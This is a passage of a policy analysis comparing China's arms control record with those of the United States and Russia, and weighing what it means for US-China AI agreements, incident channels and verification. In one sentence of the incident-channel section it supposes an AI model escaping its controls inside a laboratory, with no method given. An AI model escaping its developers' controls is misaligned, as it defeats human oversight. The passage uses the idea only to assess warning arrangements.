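China was also slow to report small arms, which the UN invites governments to add to the seven main categories. It later did, and the UN Register of Conventional Arms' *National Reports on Small Arms Exports and Imports* (2018) lists 1,940 weapons exported by China in 2017. That is surprisingly few for a country with China's arms industry, and the register has no way to check whether the figure is complete.

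## China's record beside those of the United States and Russia

China's nine-year absence from a voluntary arms register is less serious than some American and Russian conduct. Since 2002 the United States has left three arms control treaties and the Iran nuclear deal. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention for years, and Western governments accuse Russia of several violations since. But the United States and Russia have let each other's inspectors count the warheads on their missiles, which China has never done.

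In the table, Russia's entries include the Soviet Union's. "Established" means the state admitted the conduct or an international body confirmed it. "Accused" means another government alleges the conduct. That government is the United States unless the table names another. China has no row for four of the treaties because it never belonged to them.

| Treaty | State | Joined | Ratified | Withdrew | Violations | Inspections accepted |
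|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | US, Russia | 1968 | 1970 | No | None established | Civilian sites they list |
| | China | 1992 | 1992 | No | Accused: ring magnets for Pakistan, 1995 | Civilian sites it lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | US | 1972 | 1975 | No | Accused by Russia: laboratories in Ukraine | Treaty has none |
| | Russia | 1972 | 1975 | No | Established: Soviet weapons program. Accused: continuing it | Treaty has none |
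| | China | 1984 | 1984 | No | Accused: undisclosed past program, toxin research | Treaty has none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | US | 1993 | 1997 | No | Established: missed 2012 deadline for destroying its stockpile | Industry and weapons sites |
| | Russia | 1993 | 1997 | No | Established: missed the same deadline. Accused, also by Europeans: nerve-agent attacks | Industry and weapons sites |
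| | China | 1993 | 1997 | No | Accused: research on drug-based agents | Industry and sites of Japanese weapons |
| Test ban treaty | US | 1996 | No | No | None established | Not in force |
| | Russia | 1996 | 2000 | Revoked ratification, 2023 | Accused: very small tests | Not in force |
| | China | 1996 | No | No | Accused: test in June 2020 | Not in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | US | 1972 | 1972 | 2002 | None established | None, satellites only |
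| | Russia | 1972 | 1972 | No | Established: radar at Krasnoyarsk | None, satellites only |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | US | 1987 | 1988 | 2019 | Accused by Russia: launchers in Europe | Until 2001 |
| | Russia | 1987 | 1988 | No | Accused: banned cruise missile | Until 2001 |
| New START | US | 2010 | 2011 | No | Withheld data in reply to Russia | Up to 18 a year until 2020 |
| | Russia | 2010 | 2011 | Suspended, 2023 | Established: stopped data and inspections | Up to 18 a year until 2020 |
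| Open Skies | US | 1992 | 1993 | 2020 | None established | Observation flights |
| | Russia | 1992 | 2001 | 2021 | Accused: restricting flights | Observation flights |
| Border agreements | Russia, China | 1996, 1997 | In force | No | None known | Up to four a year |
| Iran deal (not a treaty) | US | 2015 | Not required | 2018 | Left while Iran was keeping its limits | Covered Iran only |
| | Russia, China | 2015 | Not required | No | None established | Covered Iran only |

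Many of the accusations come from a yearly U.S. State Department review, most recently *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The department calls conduct a "violation" when it has reached a firm conclusion and a "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. It also assesses U.S. compliance, and concluded that the United States had met all its obligations in 2024. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence.

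### American withdrawals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept each superpower's missile defenses small, so that neither could hope to strike first and then shoot down whatever the other fired back. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from it in 2002 to build a defense of the whole country. The withdrawal was legal because the treaty let a party leave if it decided its supreme interests were at risk. Moscow had said earlier that such a step would justify leaving START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, but it stayed in and negotiated another reduction. However, START II, a deeper cut that Moscow had tied to the limits on missile defense, never took effect.

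China lost something too, although it wasn't a party. Its small force had been safer while American defenses were limited.

The 2015 Iran deal is the clearest case of the United States abandoning an agreement that the other side was keeping. It wasn't a treaty, so President Trump needed no one's consent to leave in 2018. China had helped negotiate the deal and was co-leading the work on the Arak reactor, so it experienced the reversal directly.

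The next two American withdrawals were at least partly responses to Russian conduct. The intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of developing such a missile, and after years of mutual accusations it left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build these missiles without limit. In 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, saying that Russia had restricted flights. Russia left the next year.

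Like China, the United States has signed but not ratified the nuclear test ban treaty. It signed in 1996, and the Senate refused to approve ratification in 1999. The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992.

None of the American treaty withdrawals was a violation, but they still matter to a government deciding whether to sign an agreement with Washington. A partner that leaves legally gives notice, but is otherwise no more useful than one that cheats. The United States also rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001. Together, these decisions give Beijing fair grounds to doubt that an American commitment will last beyond the president who made it.

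### Russian violations

Russia has the worst record of the three. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then ran a large secret program that worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the program's existence in 1992. The U.S. State Department alleges that Russia absorbed the program instead of dismantling it and that it continues today, and points to expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons. Russia maintains that it complies, and the convention has no inspectors who could check.

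The department's case against China is weaker, and it lists China under "concerns" but Russia under "violations". It believes that China had an offensive program from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production in Beijing and Lingbao before 1972. If those dates are right, China broke the convention for a few years after joining it in 1984. China has filed yearly declarations under the convention since 1989 and has never mentioned such a program.

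Moscow also admitted in 1989 that a large radar it had built near Krasnoyarsk violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its breach of the intermediate-range missile treaty is not established in the same way, because Russia denied it and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no inspector could examine the disputed missile. The United States still made a good case, which NATO's members endorsed in 2018.

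Russia was very likely responsible for two nerve-agent attacks, though it denies both. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and his daughter Yulia with Novichok, a nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. In August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from an agent of the same family. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison used on the Skripals, but the organisation did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russia for the first attack and the European Union blamed it for the second, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. Few other governments could have made the poison, and Moscow regarded the targets as enemies. The United States has also accused Russia of using riot control agents as weapons in Ukraine, which the Chemical Weapons Convention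 forbids.

In September 2017 the OPCW announced that Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stock of roughly 40,000 tons, the largest in the world. Less than six months later, the Skripals collapsed in Salisbury. Inspectors had checked what Russia declared, but if Moscow was behind the attack, it had left something out of its declaration.

Russia took its other recent steps openly. In November 2023 it revoked its ratification of the test ban, saying it was matching the American position, though it remains a signatory. Russia also links arms control to other disputes, much as China does. In 2016 it suspended an agreement with the United States on disposing of plutonium from surplus weapons. Its complaint was reasonable, since Washington had changed its disposal method to one that Moscow said the agreement didn't allow. But Russia's conditions for resuming included an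 end to all American sanctions and a rearrangement of NATO's forces. China's demands over Taiwan look modest by comparison.

### Counting warheads under START

Set against all this is something that neither country had to do. Under START I, which took effect in 1994, the United States and Russia accepted a ceiling of 6,000 warheads each on long-range weapons. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting launchers gave a total. New START, which took effect in 2011, set limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. This time inspectors counted the warheads themselves, by a procedure that the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes:

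1. Each side gave the other a list showing how many warheads sat on each deployed missile.
2. Inspectors arrived at a base at short notice and chose one missile.
3. The host could cover the cones that hold the warheads, to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to see how many there were.
4. They compared the number with the list.

Each side could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only undeployed missiles and launchers. In 2011 both sides made all 18, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Every missile also had an identifying number, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could follow it.

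Ten missiles a year sounds like very few. But suppose that Russia had secretly put extra warheads on 10 percent of its missiles, and that inspectors picked at random. The chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

in one year, and 96 percent over three years. Russia has about 330 land-based intercontinental missiles, so 10 percent is 33. Two extra warheads on each would make 66, only about 4 percent more than the treaty allowed. A cheat would be running a high risk for very little.

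China has accepted nothing like this for its nuclear forces. Its chemical inspections are more numerous, but most take place in commercial factories. Russian officers visit its border garrisons, but they don't see warheads.

Two facts make the contrast a little less stark. First, Moscow resisted foreign inspectors for most of the Cold War and agreed to let them check its nuclear missiles only in the 1987 treaty, 38 years after its first nuclear test. By then it had rough parity with the United States and far more warheads than an attacker could destroy. China has had nuclear weapons for 62 years but has never had parity. Second, New START didn't limit or track warheads once they came off their missiles. China keeps about 95 percent of its usable warheads in storage, so an agreement to count its whole stockpile would require a kind of inspection that Washington and Moscow have never accepted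 either.

### How New START ended

The inspections stopped in March 2020, when both sides agreed to pause them because of the pandemic. They never resumed. In 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors back in, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called this a violation and withheld its own data in response.

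Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and they largely did. The State Department judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, but found no large-scale breach. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgment relied on satellites and other national means of monitoring because inspections had stopped. It was therefore less precise than inspectors' earlier counts, which could establish the number of warheads on a particular missile. The two countries also kept notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

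In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but the United States never took it up, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, gave China as a reason, telling diplomats in Geneva the next day that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", according to the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty.

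China's refusal to accept limits thus gave Washington an argument for letting its own lapse, but did not force the decision. A one-year extension would have put the United States at little disadvantage, because it has six usable warheads for each Chinese one, and Trump had told the New York Times in January that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". The federation estimates that the deployed forces of the United States and Russia could nearly double if both now load as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry. A full increase is unlikely, but even a partial one would make it harder to persuade Beijing to stop building up its arsenal.

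### Britain and France as a fairer comparison

Ten years ago China's nuclear arsenal was about the size of Britain's or France's, and even after its buildup it is closer in size to theirs than to that of the United States or Russia. Neither Britain nor France has ever accepted a treaty limit on its warheads or let foreign inspectors count them. China hasn't either, which is normal for a medium-sized nuclear power.

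On three other points it is not. Britain and France both ratified the test ban in 1998, without waiting for the United States. Like China, France never signed the 1963 ban on tests above ground, and it was still testing in the Pacific in January 1996. Yet it is now the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states to have formally closed its test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*.

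Britain and France have also declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and both have published figures for their arsenals. French presidents said in 2008 and 2020 that France had fewer than 300 warheads. Both countries are becoming less open, though. Britain now announces only a ceiling, which it raised in 2021, and President Macron said in March 2026 that France would add warheads and no longer give totals.

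Britain and France can risk more restraint than China because they are American allies and could hope for American protection if their own forces proved too small. China's main adversary is the United States. This difference helps explain why China won't stop building up its arsenal, but not very well why it won't ratify the test ban, since Beijing says it stopped testing thirty years ago.

### Fewer treaties to break

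China has the fewest withdrawals and violations in the table, partly because it had fewer opportunities for either. It could not withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty or violate New START because it was never a party to them.

Suppose one state belongs to eight burdensome treaties and has a 25 percent chance of breaking or leaving each, while another belongs to one and has a 50 percent chance of breaking or leaving it. On average, the first will abandon two treaties and the second half a treaty. A simple count therefore makes the second look four times as reliable, although it is twice as likely to abandon any given treaty. The second also has a 50 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 10 percent for the first.

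A count also leaves out the years a treaty was in force. The United States observed the limits on missile defense for almost thirty years, and both superpowers went without a whole class of missiles for most of the three decades the 1987 treaty lasted. A state that keeps a limit for thirty years and then leaves has restrained itself more than a state that never accepted the limit. But China was much weaker than either superpower, and nobody offered it a place in most of these treaties on terms it would have found attractive. Its absence is therefore less evidence of unwillingness to cooperate than a refusal would be.

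A breach by China would also be harder to detect. American analysts could suspect Russia of exceeding the New START limit by a few warheads because the treaty set a number and years of inspections had taught them what Russia had. China has promised to keep its arsenal at a "minimum level" without giving a number, so nobody can show that it has exceeded that level.

A fairer comparison uses commitments that all three share. On biological and chemical weapons, Russia's record is clearly worse than China's. The American and Chinese records are closer to each other. The established American failing is that the country finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023, eleven years late, though under inspection. The accusations against China are more serious, but they are unproven and come from the United States, its main rival. The United States and China have both signed but not ratified the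 nuclear test ban treaty, and of the two, only China has been accused of testing since.

China's non-treaty promises in the 1990s to limit missile exports were about as durable as the United States' commitment to the Iran nuclear deal. The United States announced that it was leaving the deal, while China kept repeating its promises as its companies continued to export.

The border agreements are the best test of how China behaves under a burdensome treaty, because they set numerical ceilings and require military inspections. Europe had a similar arrangement, the 1990 treaty that capped tanks, artillery and aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals. Russia withdrew from it in November 2023, and the United States suspended its participation a month later. Russia's border agreements with China are still in force.

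## What China has agreed to on AI

China has made public promises about AI, held talks with the United States and agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. It has not accepted anything on AI like the troop ceilings and military inspections on its border with Russia. The table places each step on the ladder from declaration to challenge inspection.

| Date | What China agreed to or proposed | Other parties | Verification |
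|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | A ban on using fully autonomous weapons | Its own proposal | Declaration |
| February 2023 | A call for responsible use of military AI | Governments at a summit in The Hague, including the US | Declaration |
| November 2023 | The Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | Governments at a summit in Britain, including the US | Declaration |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | US | None, because they produced no commitment |
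| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | US | Declaration |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI | US | None, because it is only a commitment to meet |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | US | At most a thin form of data exchange, if it works |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | US, which is the only side to have reported it | Declaration |

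None of these steps sets a cap, and China has not agreed to limit its compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), report how much it has, or let anyone inspect a data center or laboratory. The United States hasn't agreed to any of this either.

### Banning use but not development

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human operator. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In April 2018 China told the other members that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Under such a treaty, an army could design, test and stockpile these weapons as long as it never used them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of poison gas, and several of its members kept building up stocks for decades. A ban on use also gives inspectors very little to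 look for before a war starts.

China's definition made the ban narrower still. A weapon counted as fully autonomous only if it was lethal, worked without human intervention from start to finish, could not be stopped once it had started, killed indiscriminately and could learn to do things its makers hadn't expected. Few militaries would want such a weapon. The ban would allow a drone that picks its own targets if its operator could recall it. In 2022 China suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but it described the unacceptable ones in much the same terms.

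The United States opposed any ban, so China was again asking for something it was unlikely to get. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. China abstained, and the United States voted in favor.

China has become less willing to endorse non-binding statements on military AI. China and the United States both endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague. The United States also endorsed the more detailed document from the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Neither country signed the text from the third, in Spain in February 2026. China has also not joined an American declaration on military AI that dozens of governments have joined since 2023.

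One likely reason is who drafted them. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office argues that rules made by blocs of countries "cannot replace universally accepted international norms". On 16 November 2026, when asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, the spokeswoman Mao Ning said nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles on AI, according to China's Foreign Ministry. Beijing makes the same complaint about the groups that control nuclear and chemical exports. But China endorsed the text from the summit in The Hague, which was hosted by the Netherlands, an American ally, so who drafted the documents can't be the whole explanation. The later documents were also more specific.

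### What the white paper asks for

The State Council Information Office covers military AI in a short passage of the white paper. It wants humans to bear ultimate responsibility and keep "all relevant weapons systems" under their control, but doesn't define which systems are relevant. It asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent in developing military AI, and says international humanitarian law applies. It supports a UN-centered framework that is open to every country and based on broad consensus. It also wants an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", which must include American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

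In the same passage, China promises that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race" and says it is bringing AI into its own forces in line with "global military revolution trends". It is hard to tell a military that is keeping up with others from one that is racing them, and the government gives no figures that would help. Its promise never to join a nuclear arms race has the same weakness.

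The passage on AI doesn't mention verification, a treaty or the disclosure of information, though in the same white paper Beijing calls for a binding agreement on weapons in space and for verification against biological weapons. Beijing didn't call for AI verification in 2025, even though doing so would probably have carried just as little risk, since Washington was likely to refuse.

China may have left out a demand for verification because it thought nobody yet knew how to check limits on software, which would have made the demand sound empty. It may also have avoided putting the demand on record because it dislikes the idea of foreigners in its data centers. The omission alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and a later paper could easily add the demand. For now, China's stated position on AI is weaker than its stated position on biological weapons.

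### Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden.

Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. This is still the clearest commitment on military AI that China has made to the United States.

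The promise probably required little change in China. The State Council Information Office describes the command of China's nuclear forces as "highly centralized", and the Communist Party's leaders have no obvious wish to let a machine decide. The promise also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If China is preparing to launch on warning, software could shape what its leaders believe about an incoming attack without making the choice for them, and outsiders could not tell how much the leaders rely on it.

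### Two accounts of the September agreement

AI returned to the agenda with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with giving AI "a more pragmatic framework" in US-China relations. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford University forum, were less sure of the newly announced channels. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue. Chinese state media presented it as an American request, made because Washington feared it was losing its lead.

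The officials met in New York in September during trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent led for Washington on the incident channel. Finance and trade officials don't command armies or run AI laboratories, which may limit what they can settle.

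The two governments announced the results on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington. According to the three-sentence Chinese text, the countries would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced the same two steps and scheduled the next meeting "by November".

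The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text says "artificial intelligence" throughout. When asked, China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, and kept using its own. The difference probably changes nothing in practice, since the Trump administration applies "super intelligence" to AI in general. But the White House reported an agreement on the term, while Beijing expressed only respect for it, which is a reason to read later American accounts with some care.

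Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, reports that American accounts set the threshold at serious threats to national security, such as an AI system attacking critical infrastructure. The commentator asks who would decide whether an incident met that threshold, and expects China to resist any arrangement in which Washington decides alone. The commentator also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had described the hotline as still a concept.

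A near miss earlier in the year shows what such a channel might be used for. According to Huxiu's account of a CNN investigation, American military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment. The incident resembles the *Yinhe* affair, except that the false intelligence came from a chatbot. The commentator thinks that CNN's story, published on 18 September, led to the deal. Reuters had reported the plan two months earlier, so the story can't have started the talks, but it may have made them more urgent.

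The channel would have helped in that case only if the Americans had been willing to call Beijing and admit what their software had done. A simple calculation shows when a government would do that. Suppose admitting an incident costs it *C* in embarrassment and lost secrets, and a warning brings it a benefit *W*, such as avoiding retaliation by mistake. If it keeps quiet, there is a chance *p* that the other side finds out anyway, and then concealment costs it *H*. It does better to call if

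*W* + *pH* > *C*

With the made-up values *W* = 2, *H* = 20 and *C* = 10, the government should call if the other side has more than a 40 percent chance of finding out. The chance would probably be higher than that if a Chinese model broke into American banks. It would be too low if a model escaped its controls inside a Chinese or American laboratory and the other side had a 10 percent chance of discovering it. China's launch notices to Russia are easier to rely on, because Russia would see an unannounced launch anyway. The other side may have no way of noticing the AI incidents it most needs to hear about.

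So the channel is a confidence-building measure. It could reduce the danger that one country mistakes an accident for an attack, but it wouldn't show either government how capable the other's models are.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, before that month's summit, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Sharing test methods is useful but reveals much less than sharing results, because a laboratory can explain how it checks whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon without saying whether its own models can.

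A week later the round had still not happened, and no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the same day they joined Putin in endorsing a three-way nuclear dialogue. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen "communication and coordination" on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This official Chinese account doesn't report any agreement on AI or mention its military uses.

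The agreement appears only in the American version. Bessent told CNBC the next day, in remarks carried by AsiaOne, that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes. He then limited this to "major military actions", and later to launching a "major military operation". Ships in both navies carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a sailor might react too slowly. A rule about any military decision would forbid that. A rule about major operations would allow it, and would also let a general approve a campaign and leave software to choose every target in it.

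The narrower reading is more plausible, since neither military is likely to have given up its automatic defenses in a conversation between presidents. Read that way, the understanding would add almost nothing to what China had already said in its white paper. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

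Beijing may well accept the idea, which fits its past statements on human control. But both governments published the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, and this time only one has done so. Given the confusion over "super intelligence", Bessent's account is decent evidence that the leaders discussed the subject, but weaker evidence that they agreed on a rule.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions it. Even if officials did meet in Shenzhen, the one AI result that Bessent claimed from the trip came from the two presidents.

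### Which side is holding back

Trump has shown little interest in binding rules. When he and Xi agreed on the alert system in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026)). China could not have secured a verified agreement at that meeting even if it had wanted one, so it is not solely responsible for the lack of verification.

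That doesn't show that China wanted one. Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closest to proposing rules in October, when he told two American visitors that the countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). He didn't name any rules or say how compliance would be checked. Xi's call in Shenzhen for coordination was equally general. Because Trump opposes regulation, Beijing can look like the more responsible side without saying what it would accept.

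A better sign is that China kept talking under pressure. On 8 September American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, and China's Foreign Ministry rejected the charge, according to Huxiu. The first session of the dialogue went ahead less than two weeks later. On 16 November the US Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Xi still met Trump that week. In 2024, by contrast, China suspended its nuclear talks with Washington over US arms sales to Taiwan.

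The difference may have less to do with AI than with the AI dialogue being part of trade negotiations, in which Beijing wants lower tariffs. Walking out would therefore hurt Beijing more than leaving the nuclear talks did. If the November round didn't happen, the new chip restrictions could be the reason.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish the military AI understanding as a joint text. That would settle whether the two governments agreed to the same thing, without requiring either side to admit inspectors or disclose figures.

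## Which parts of the record carry over to AI

China's promises on AI are all at or near the bottom of the scale from declarations to challenge inspections, but it has accepted much stronger commitments on chemical weapons and border troops. The older cases are a guide to what China would accept on AI only if the reasons for its behavior then would also apply to AI. The table compares the nine cases on four questions: what other states asked of China, whom else the commitment bound, how burdensome it was and whether China complied.

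| Case | What others asked of China | Who else it bound | Burden on China | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not to spread nuclear weapons | Almost everyone, with heavier duties for states without the bomb | Low, since it kept its weapons | Joined in 1992, with disputed transfers afterwards |
| Missile and nuclear exports | To stop supplying Pakistan and Iran | Members of the supplier groups | Moderate: lost sales and influence | Ended most state transfers, tolerated many by companies |
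| Chemical weapons | To open its industry to inspectors | All members equally | Moderate for companies, low for the military | Hosts inspections, no established breach |
| Nuclear test ban | To stop testing and host monitoring stations | All members equally, once in force | High for a country with few tests | Signed but not ratified, accused of one test |
| Biological weapons protocol | To accept declarations and visits | All members equally | Possibly high | Bargained for weaker checks before the US ended the talks |
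| Fissile material and space | To stop making bomb material | All parties to a treaty; the other four nuclear-weapon states already have moratoriums | High while its arsenal grows | Blocked talks until 2003, declares no moratorium |
| Warhead limits | To cap its arsenal and disclose its size | The US and Russia, which have far more | High | Refused, but kept its no-first-use pledge |
| North Korea and Iran | To vote for sanctions and enforce them | All UN members | Moderate: trade and influence | Voted for them until 2017, enforced them unevenly, then used vetoes |
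| Border forces, landmines, arms trade | Troop ceilings, giving up mines, export rules | Neighbors equally on the border; treaty members elsewhere | Moderate on the border, high for mines, low for exports | Accepted the ceilings and export rules, refused the mine ban |

### What the acceptances have in common

The best predictor of China's choices is how much an agreement would restrict its military. China accepted the NPT, the chemical convention and the Arms Trade Treaty, which restricted its armed forces little. It refused warhead caps, a production moratorium and the mine ban, which would have restricted them more. The main exceptions are the test ban, which China signed although it had more to gain from testing than the United States did, and the border ceilings, which limited its army on a frontier where it had fought in 1969. In both cases, stronger countries gave something up too.

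Equal terms also help, but mostly when unequal ones would hurt China. It joined the NPT, the most unequal treaty in the table, because the inequality favored it. And equal terms didn't persuade it to ratify the test ban or give up landmines.

Taking part in the negotiations matters less consistently. China helped write the chemical convention, the test ban and the border agreements, and it has often resisted rules drafted without it, such as the missile export guidelines. The NPT is again the exception, since China joined without having helped write the text or getting any of it changed. Chinese specialists raise the same point about AI. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that Washington defines alone, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.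 Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University, objects in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American institutions set the standards for judging American companies' models, and wants verification that is "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

Outside pressure has been more reliable at getting China to make promises than at getting it to keep them. Sanctions led China to make much the same missile pledge three times. Isolation probably led it to join the NPT sooner, but the US attempt in 2020 to shame it into joining arms talks with Russia achieved nothing. Pressure worked best in 1997, when Washington could name specific projects and offer reactor trade in return for China's promise to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

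Who the other party is may matter as much as any of these four factors. China notifies Russia of its missile launches under an agreement, but has no such agreement with the United States. The foreigners who have inspected its factories came from an international body, and those who have inspected its garrisons came from Russia and Central Asia. China has never given American officials a regular right to inspect anything comparable, and an AI agreement would need the United States as the other party.

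With nine cases and five possible explanations, some combination of explanations was bound to fit reasonably well. Only one, that China cooperates when it gives up little militarily, would still hold no matter which single case was removed.

### Three readings of the record

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would pursue AI arms control in bad faith. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They say Beijing would want a treaty for two reasons. First, it "intends to cheat". American law would hold American companies to the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. Second, China is behind in AI models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while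 it sped up.

Very little of their evidence comes from Chinese arms control. They cite trade agreements as evidence of China's conduct, and their arms control examples are Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, another American think tank, supports talks with Beijing but warns against signing anything. Its examples also come from other countries. Japan abandoned the 1922 naval treaty in 1934, after its rivals had planned their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program.

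These cases show that a determined government can turn a treaty to its advantage. But Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond, so enforcement failed. The Soviet program grew under a convention that had no inspections, and neither case shows how China behaves when it is inspected.

China's own record supports this reading better than the evidence Dodge and Hochberg use. China delivered missiles to Pakistan months after promising to follow the export guidelines, and the rocket fuel ingredients for Iran left port after newspapers had named the ships. In both cases, no treaty gave outsiders a right to check. The strongest evidence against this reading is the border with Russia, where China has been subject to numerical limits and military inspections since the late 1990s with no known breach, though only the parties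 have vouched for that.

The conditional reading is that China accepts checks when the terms are equal and it isn't far behind. The best evidence for this reading is the border agreements, in which China accepted ceilings and foreign military inspectors, both of which it refuses for nuclear weapons. Gallagher likewise disputes the claim that China is "just not interested" in arms control, pointing to some progress under President Obama. The reading also explains China's refusals on nuclear weapons, since the limits other countries have proposed would leave it far behind.

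China has been reluctant to agree with Washington even on measures that limit nobody's weapons, such as launch notices. This is the strongest evidence against the view that China refuses arms control because it has fewer warheads, since the terms would be equal and being behind is no reason to refuse them. That view is also hard to test because Beijing has never said how many warheads would be enough, so anyone can explain a refusal by saying that China was still too far behind.

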